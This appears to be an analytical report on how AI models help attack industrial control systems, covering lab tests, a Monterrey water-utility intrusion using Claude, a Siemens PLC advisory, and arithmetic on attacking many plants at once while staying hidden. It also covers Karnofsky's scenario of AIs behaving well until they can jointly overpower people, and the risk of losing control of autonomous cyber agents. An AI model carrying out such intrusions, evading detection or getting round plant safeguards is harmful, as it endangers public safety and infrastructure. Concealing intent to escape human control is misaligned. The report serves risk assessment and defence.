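The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran the most complete demonstration, in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. Help Net Security describes a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The networks were in separate zones, as in a working plant. Booz Allen told the models which parts of the network to attack but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight of the company's objectives, according to results it published on 6 October and calls preliminary.

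In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), an article on a Greek technology news site, reports that the model first mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement.

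The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to change what operators saw but edited the wrong version of the display, so it checked which version the control room was using and changed that one. The same model found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. It could have used the gateway to send commands to the controllers while falsifying the operators' screens, a combination that Stuxnet's makers had to build for one plant. The gateway would also have given an attacker the kind of detailed feedback that helped the agents in PLCBench.

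Existing firewalls, separate network zones and security software slowed the models or blocked some of their actions. In one run, a local control setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely, much as the key switch on the Triconex controllers would probably have stopped Triton. But the models often found another way. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, though probably not as quickly.

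The models needed human approval before every exploit and every action with a physical effect. The approver could catch dangerous mistakes, so the test does not show how the models would have done alone. Unlike PLCBench, the test included a real physical effect, but the arm's movement was controlled and did not require the model to work out how to damage a process. Achieving eight objectives is also weaker evidence of reliability than PLCBench's repeated runs.

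Forescout, which sells security for connected devices, looked at a narrower problem. It already had an exploit that gave an attacker control of one PLC made by the German company WAGO, and wanted to know whether AI could adapt the exploit to a similar PLC. The AI, Anthropic's Claude, had the original exploit, the second controller's software and the device itself for testing.

Claude succeeded, but a researcher had to correct its false leads, explain parts of the controller's code and show it where the relevant flaw was. Forescout also switched to a more capable version of Claude partway through. The final stage alone cost $535.74 in computing and took 8 hours and 32 minutes of work over several days. Forescout admits the researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI.

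Once the exploit worked, Claude produced two simple payloads within 12 minutes, which only made the controller send network messages and did not affect any physical process. Forescout then asked Claude to plan a tool for controlling the PLC remotely, and one of Claude's experiments permanently disabled the device. An attacker who wanted lasting control would have lost it and needed another controller to continue testing.

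The $536 limits breadth less than it may seem to, because an attacker has to pay it for each new controller model, not for each site. The finished exploit should work on other controllers of the same model with the same software. The specialist's time is harder to scale, at least until AI needs less help. Even then, a working exploit gives an attacker access to a controller but not knowledge of what the controller does at a particular plant.

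Frenos, the third company, tested only planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that ten models received information about possible industrial targets and had to plan the steps of an attack. Three produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%.

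Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the study ran 16,980 tests. Of these, 2,520 were attempts at complete plans, and most of the others were individual decisions. Even a large number of written plans can't show whether any of them would work at a plant. Frenos said the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. It also said the study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

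A plan with a missing step might still help a skilled attacker, who could fill the gap, but a novice might not notice that anything was missing. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas thinks the models would do better with more sophisticated software that gave them context and feedback. That seems likely, since results in PLCBench were much better when feedback was richer.

### A water utility in Monterrey

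Attackers had used AI to look for industrial systems before most of these tests took place. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

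The attacker apparently had no plan to attack industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. After entering the utility's office network in January, they told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to systems for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, and identified it as an important target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, put together likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the industrial network.

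Claude still saved the attacker a lot of work. Dragos says Claude recognised the industrial connection within hours, while a person exploring the network by hand would typically need much longer. One of Claude's scripts had grown to 17,000 lines, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. But Dragos also says that the techniques were already public and that the models gave the attacker no new way to attack industrial equipment. Dragos sells industrial security, so the opposite finding would more obviously have helped its business.

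There is little evidence from Monterrey that AI has begun to supply the knowledge of machinery that attackers have lacked, although Help Net Security presents the case that way. Claude recognised that a server mattered to a water utility, which is useful when choosing a target. The published account does not show that it worked out what would harm the utility's pumps or pipes, and it never had the chance to try because the login failed.

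### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) reported that attackers were using AI against PLCs themselves. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says the attackers search the internet for exposed or poorly protected Siemens controllers. They use AI to write scripts that connect to the controllers and exploit known weaknesses, and disguise these scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The targets include factories, energy companies, water systems and food producers, and some targeted models are safety controllers.

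The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to develop such tools. They do not say by how much, or how well the scripts work. But PLCBench gives some reason to take the warning seriously. Its Siemens controller, an S7-300, is from a series on the agencies' list, and it was the easiest of the four for the agents. Every model could read data from it, and GPT-5.5 caused the harmful state in every run.

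The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing tools so they can disrupt equipment later. The agencies list equipment damage, safety incidents and long shutdowns as possible consequences, but do not report that the attackers have caused any. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory appeared about three weeks after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems but does not name a group or country, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026).

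The attacker in Monterrey never reached a controller, so they stopped before PLCBench's first stage. The attackers in the August advisory got further, since the agencies report that they read and wrote data on Siemens PLCs. The advisory does not show that these changes affected a pump, a valve or any other part of a physical process, let alone that an attacker kept a process in a harmful state.

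## Whether an AI could carry out many deep attacks at once

There is no public case of an attacker using AI to damage even one industrial plant, so any judgment about whether AI could damage 50 on the same day has to rely on tests of separate steps. Together, these tests cover most of the path from an office network to a harmful state in a simulated process, but nobody has published a test of the whole sequence against active defenders.

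### The case that it could

Deep attacks have been rare largely because few people can carry them out. The makers of Stuxnet would have needed about 50 teams, each with someone who understood the equipment, to attack 50 plants at once. An attacker with one capable AI model can run as many copies as they can pay for, all with the same knowledge of Windows, industrial protocols and boilers.

Each copy of the AI could attack one plant. It would find its own way into the network, read the drawings and manuals there, learn which values affect the process, and write an attack for that plant alone. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predict the same change in ordinary cybercrime. Attackers have usually looked for a flaw in a product with millions of users and then attacked every victim the same way. The researchers argue that language models can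 instead find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users each, and tailor an attack to each victim. This would make targeted attacks scalable, in Herley's terms. Carlini and colleagues found some of these attacks still too expensive for wide use in 2025, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper.

The copies could also share what they learned. PLCBench did not allow this, because every run started from the same fixed instructions. Three of the five models therefore never read data from the two most difficult controllers, although the other two sometimes did. A real attacker would give the working code to every other copy after the first success.

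Zhou and colleagues also found that when the agents faced one simple protocol instead of four, every run managed to change a process variable, but the agents were no better at keeping the process in the harmful state. This suggests that sharing lessons about equipment would help more copies reach the process, but each copy would still have to learn how its own process behaves.

Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues that fully autonomous cyber operations would be extraordinarily valuable to states, and that states are now testing the building blocks for such systems.

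### What each plant would still require

AI has probably lowered the cost of gaining access more than the other costs of a deep attack. AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that copies of an AI agent could work through many company networks in parallel for a few hundred dollars each, at least where nobody is monitoring the networks. Help Net Security reports that Britain's NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But an agent can't reach a plant's network on its own if the network has no outside connection. The attackers still need a contractor's laptop or a recruit, as they did at Natanz, and they may have to wait months for the contractor's next visit. Many of the sites that attackers have reached since 2022 weren't isolated in this way.

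Process knowledge is harder to judge. A model can draw on the manuals of more products than any engineer can, and GPT-5.5 usually worked out which memory location belonged to which pump or heater. For common machines, general knowledge may be enough to tell what would break them. But some facts about a plant exist only in a private document or in the memory of its staff, and an agent might discover one of these, such as a relief valve added after an accident, only when its attack failed.

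The payload may need the least human work. In PLCBench there was hardly a separate payload, because an agent's experiments became the attack as soon as one of them worked. Attacking 50 plants on the same day is more complicated. The copies of the agent that finish preparing first would have to stay hidden until the last is ready, and the plants may change while they wait. All 50 copies could instead start experimenting at the same hour, so that what they learn doesn't go out of date, but each would then have to learn how its plant works while the operators could notice.

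AI helps least with testing an attack. Attackers can rarely obtain a replica of the refinery they are targeting. An AI could write a simulation of it, which would catch some crude mistakes, but the simulation would contain only information the AI already had, so it would not reveal a relief valve missing from that information.

Experiments on the real plant are limited by how fast the plant responds. If an agent needs ten trial changes and the temperature takes three hours to settle after each, the experiments take 30 hours, however fast the agent thinks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that in digital work, AI promises to speed up slow tasks, such as finding flaws and working out how a program functions, but not actions that are already fast, and that attackers may need to stay slow anyway to avoid detection. Running 50 copies in parallel, one per plant,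 would keep the whole operation to 30 hours, but each plant's staff would have that long to notice something.

Even a well-tested attack may be stopped by a mechanical safeguard or an operator who closes a valve by hand. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, argues that faster attacks leave less time for fail-safes to act and for operators to decide how to respond. This argument is reasonable for operators but much weaker for mechanical fail-safes. A relief valve opens when the pressure reaches its limit, and planning an attack faster doesn't make the pressure rise faster. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which considers autonomous cyberweapons a credible path to catastrophe, proposes analogue resilience as one defence.

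In the invented example of the bespoke attack, suppose AI removed 95% of the human work on access, process knowledge and payloads, but only half of the testing. Each further plant would take 140 days of work instead of 1,000, and 100 of those days would be testing. Fifty plants would take 7,500 days, or about 38 people working for a year instead of about 250. A large intelligence service could assign 38 people.

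### Fifty targets in numbers

The calculations below are illustrations, and most of their inputs are assumptions. Suppose an attacker assigns one copy of a model to each of 50 plants, and a copy that gains access has a 79% chance of causing the physical effect, which was GPT-5.5's overall success rate in PLCBench. If each copy has a 10% chance of gaining access, the attacker would on average get into five plants and cause the effect at about four. If the chance is 50%, the attacker would get into 25 and cause the effect at about 20.

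The number of successes therefore depends heavily on the chance of access, which nobody knows for a typical plant. The uncertainty in PLCBench's own measurement is smaller. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 92%, which would change the 20 successes to between 17 and 23.

A bigger problem is that the laboratory rate may not apply to real plants. Real plants have operators and often independent safety systems, and 30 seconds in a harmful state might not damage anything. If only one attempt in ten worked after access, the attacker would succeed at two or three of the 25, and probably at none or one of the five. Newer models and human help could raise the rate again.

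The calculation also treats the 50 attempts as independent. Suppose instead that all the plants use the same remote-access product, and that the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in it. The average is still about four successes, but the attacker now has a 10% chance of getting into all 50 plants and succeeding at about 40, and otherwise gets into none. With independent attempts, the attacker would fail everywhere less than 2% of the time, but would practically never succeed at 40. A government that wants some effect on a particular day may prefer independent attempts. For the victims, the shared flaw is probably more dangerous, because a country that can cope with four damaged plants may not be able to cope with 40.

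Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, whereas fifty human teams would tend to make different mistakes. GPT-5.5 never failed on PLCBench's Siemens controller but failed half the time on the Mitsubishi. If all 25 plants in the example used the Siemens controller, the attacker might succeed at every one. If they all used the Mitsubishi, the attacker might succeed at about half.

The attackers must also stay hidden until they are ready. Suppose they are already inside a number of plants, and each intrusion has a 2% chance of being discovered before the day of the attack. The last two columns assume the same 79% chance of physical success.

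| Hidden intrusions | Chance that all stay hidden | Average successes if one discovery stops every attack | Average successes if it stops only that one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 67% | 11 | 15 |
| 50 | 36% | 14 | 39 |
| 100 | 13% | 10 | 77 |
| 200 | 2% | 3 | 155 |

If one discovery alerts every victim and they all act in time, the attacker does best with about 50 intrusions and loses by running more copies of the AI to add to them. If victims don't warn each other, every further copy adds to the damage.

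Real defenders are somewhere in between, and often closer to the last column. The Ukrainian power companies, for example, ignored signs of intruders before the 2015 blackout. Even a good warning takes time to reach a small water utility, which may have nobody available to act on it. Attackers who learn that one victim has found them can also strike immediately with whatever they have ready.

Here, too, the intrusions may not be independent. If every copy uses the same method to avoid the same security product, the chance that all 50 stay hidden is higher than 36%. But once somebody recognises the method, defenders can look for it everywhere.

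Speed could help the attackers a great deal. Suppose the 2% is each intrusion's risk of discovery per month. If the 50 intrusions last six months, the chance that all stay hidden is only 0.2%. That chance rises to 36% if AI shortens the work to one month, and to about 80% if it shortens it to one week. This assumes that a fast intruder is no more conspicuous per day than a slow one. An agent that makes six months' worth of suspicious connections in a week may lose the whole advantage, and Irregular's tests suggest that newer models have hardly improved at evading detection.

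### One supplier, many plants

An attacker can avoid most of the 50 intrusions by breaking into a company that all 50 plants depend on. Companies that make or maintain turbines, pumps and solar equipment often keep a remote connection to the machines so they can find faults. Office networks also share suppliers. AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services to check their users' identities and on outside firms to manage some of their systems, according to Help Net Security.

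Attackers who reach many customers through one supplier have so far mostly sent the same command to every device. That worked on Viasat's modems, and a similar approach worked on French refrigerators, but at most industrial sites one command would do different things or nothing at all. With AI, an attacker who controlled a maintenance company's connections could assign a copy of a model to each customer, and each copy could look for ways to do harm there. This would combine the breadth of the supplier's access with the separate work at each site that depth requires. It may be the most plausible way to achieve both, though no public case shows anyone doing it.

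A supplier that learns an attacker is using its remote connections to equipment can switch off those connections, which would stop all the copies of the AI at once. Many of these connections only let the supplier read data, so an attacker could use them to study the equipment but not control it.

Gaining access to a supplier doesn't guarantee a useful result. In *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*, Maschmeyer (2022) reports that a senior Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss of communications" after the Viasat attack. But a source in Ukraine told Maschmeyer there was no evidence that it had affected military operations.

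### Air conditioners against the grid

An attacker could also avoid bespoke work by targeting the power grid, where many trivial effects can combine into a serious one. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated a botnet of internet-connected appliances that use a lot of electricity, such as air conditioners and water heaters. If an attacker switches on hundreds of thousands of these appliances at once, demand suddenly exceeds supply and the generators slow down. Generators that slow too much disconnect to avoid damage, which reduces supply further. Power lines can fail in a similar chain, because when an overloaded line switches off, its current moves to neighbouring lines.

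A 30% jump in demand disconnected all the generators in a model of the western US grid. In a model of the Polish grid, a rise of only 1% caused 263 lines to fail and affected 86% of the load.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that the earlier work had left out important protections. When a grid slows down, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers that the operators have chosen in advance, avoiding places such as hospitals. This reduces demand before the generators have to disconnect. The equipment that protects power lines also tolerates overloads for a time that depends on their size. The earlier study had also examined generators and lines in separate models, and the generator model had only nine connection points.

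Huang and colleagues added these protections to a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The attacks from the earlier work caused no blackout in this model. The researchers then tried stronger attacks, such as switching appliances on and off repeatedly to weaken the grid before the main attack. Even the most powerful, which required more than eight million air conditioners, did not bring down the whole grid. Instead, the grid split into separate parts, or the protections deliberately cut off some customers. Eight million is about 13 times the number of devices in Mirai, a botnet of more than 600,000 cameras and other devices.

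Their results suggest that a total collapse, after which operators would need days to restart the grid, is unlikely. But some customers would still lose power, and a grid that has split into several parts is more vulnerable to the next failure. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) challenged the conclusion about total collapse, arguing that an attacker with extra knowledge of the grid and its current state could launch more sophisticated attacks.

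An attacker using the appliances therefore still needs process knowledge, but of one very large system instead of 50 plants. An AI could help analyze the grid if the attacker had good data about it. It could also help assemble the botnet, because the appliances come in many models, and Carlini and colleagues expect AI to make it cheap to find flaws in many less common products.

### Fifty generators

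A regional disaster may require only dozens of deep attacks. *Business Blackout* (2015), a study that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published with the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack on power stations in the north-eastern United States to estimate what it would cost insurers. The study calls the scenario improbable but technically possible.

In the scenario, a small team of hired hackers spends months getting malware into control rooms. They compromise more than 100 sites, but protective relays make the attack unworkable at 57% of the control rooms. They can still reach more than 70 generators because one control room typically runs several. A second team watches for signs that anyone has found the malware. A few companies notice extra traffic, but they take it for a fault, reinstall the software on the affected computers and tell nobody.

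On a July day, the attackers push 50 generators out of step with the grid, as researchers did to one in the Aurora test, and the machines burn out. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power across 15 states and Washington DC. Owners of undamaged generators keep them switched off until they understand what happened. About half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks.

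Lloyd's worked out three versions. The last column gives the estimated loss to the US economy over five years.

| Version | Damaged generators | Weeks until power is 90% restored | Economic loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 50 | 2 | $243 billion |
| Longer outage | 50 | 3 | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 | $1,024 billion |

The first two versions have the same number of broken generators, but the second costs more than twice as much because people are without power for longer. So an attacker could add as much harm by slowing repairs as by hitting many more machines.

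The attackers might need fewer than 50 successful attacks. If each control room ran three generators, for example, 17 control rooms would be enough. With the 79% rate from PLCBench, which did not test generators, they would have to target about 43 control rooms if the chance of access were 50%, or about 215 if it were 10%. If the attack worked at 43% of the control rooms they entered, as in the Lloyd's scenario, they would have to target about 80 with a 50% chance of access, or about 400 with a 10% chance. An AI operation could probably attempt any of these numbers, but the larger ones would give defenders many more chances to discover it.

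The scenario may make the attack look easier than it is. The hackers damage all 50 generators they choose, whereas the makers of Industroyer failed at the damaging stage of their attack on one substation. Outside a test, no hacker is known to have destroyed a utility's generator. Lloyd's also wrote the scenario before AI could do any of this work, and assumed a small human team would be enough. The attackers' main limits were the relays and the risk of discovery. AI would help little against the relays unless it could disable them or find the plants that lacked them.

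### Whether AI breaks the trilemma

The tradeoffs in Maschmeyer's trilemma come largely from the time attackers need to learn an unfamiliar system, and AI could shorten that time. If a model learns a system in days instead of months, the attacker can act sooner without knowing less about the system. Fifty copies could learn 50 systems in parallel, which would let the attacker reach more targets in the same time. Control might also improve, because each target would have its own copy watching the readings and correcting mistakes, whereas NotPetya's makers could do little once it had spread.

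But the attacker would have to trust the copies. Nobody could check the decisions of 50 agents on 50 unfamiliar processes without losing the speed that makes AI attractive. One of them might attack the wrong plant or cause far more harm than its operators wanted. The 2025 paper on military AI cyber agents argues that people have paid too little attention to the risk of states losing control of such systems.

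The need for secrecy may be the most durable constraint. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers because it is good at detection and bad at deception. Irregular's results on evasion fit the claim that AI is bad at deception. AI's skill at detection helps defenders only if they have installed an AI detector and respond to its alarms. A large electricity company may do both, but many of the water utilities that attackers reached in 2026 had left controllers exposed to the internet.

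In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, had to deal with complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. AI could largely remove the shortage of experts. It can improve predictions only where the attacker has good information about the targeted plant, and the secrecy rules would remain unless governments changed them.

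On this evidence, AI greatly loosens the limits of the trilemma but doesn't remove them. It most helps an attacker who can choose from many poorly monitored targets and doesn't mind which of them break. It is much less help to an attacker who needs to break a specific, well-defended plant on a specific day.

### Damage in many countries and control over them

Some writers fear much more than a regional blackout. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity if they worked together to do so. He left aside why they might want to. His argument did not require AI to be more intelligent than people. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, over a thousand times the number of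 people who worked at Google or Intel.

If that is even roughly right, a shortage of skilled labour would no longer limit attacks on industry. The hypothetical bespoke attack on 100 plants takes 100,500 days of work, which a million copies could do in a few hours if the work could be divided evenly. In practice it would take longer, because much of the work consists of waiting for access or for a process to respond.

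Karnofsky did not claim that hacking infrastructure would be enough for AIs to win. In his account, they would also need servers that people could not shut down, money, human allies, and weapons or robots. They would mostly behave well until they could act together with a good chance of success. He did mention AIs infiltrating the world's computers so thoroughly that they could disable or control most equipment, but that goes far beyond attacking 50 plants or even 5,000.

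Disabling equipment is also much easier than controlling it for long. An attacker who burns out a generator can't use it afterwards. To keep control of a working plant, they have to stop its owners from disconnecting the network, replacing the controllers or running the machines by hand. Damage may not force a government to obey. Maschmeyer points out that Russia resorted to open war in Ukraine in 2022 after years of subversion, including cyberattacks, failed to achieve Russia's goals there. AIs that caused blackouts everywhere would cut the power to their own computers unless they first secured a separate supply.

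One objection to Karnofsky's argument is that different companies and governments would have their own AIs, which could defend against an attack. He replied that this would not help if the AIs collectively sided against people. The objection is stronger when a human attacker uses AI against other countries, because the defenders' AIs would have no reason to help the attacker.

Causing severe damage in many countries requires much less than lasting control. Ten attacks of the size that Lloyd's describes would break 500 generators, which would mean getting into roughly 170 control rooms if each ran three generators. If each intrusion had a 2% chance of discovery and one discovery stopped the whole operation, it would have only about a 3% chance of staying hidden. If victims did not share warnings, most of the operation might succeed.

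The total harm could then be more than ten times that of a single attack. The same few manufacturers would have to repair or replace the generators in all ten regions, and no region could borrow much equipment or many engineers from the others. Power would therefore stay off for longer. In one of the Lloyd's scenarios, a longer outage more than doubled the loss even though no more machines were broken. The attackers might also be able to strike again. Lloyd's assumes that investigators would need about a year to find and clean all the infected systems, and until then some undamaged power stations would remain vulnerable to the same attack.
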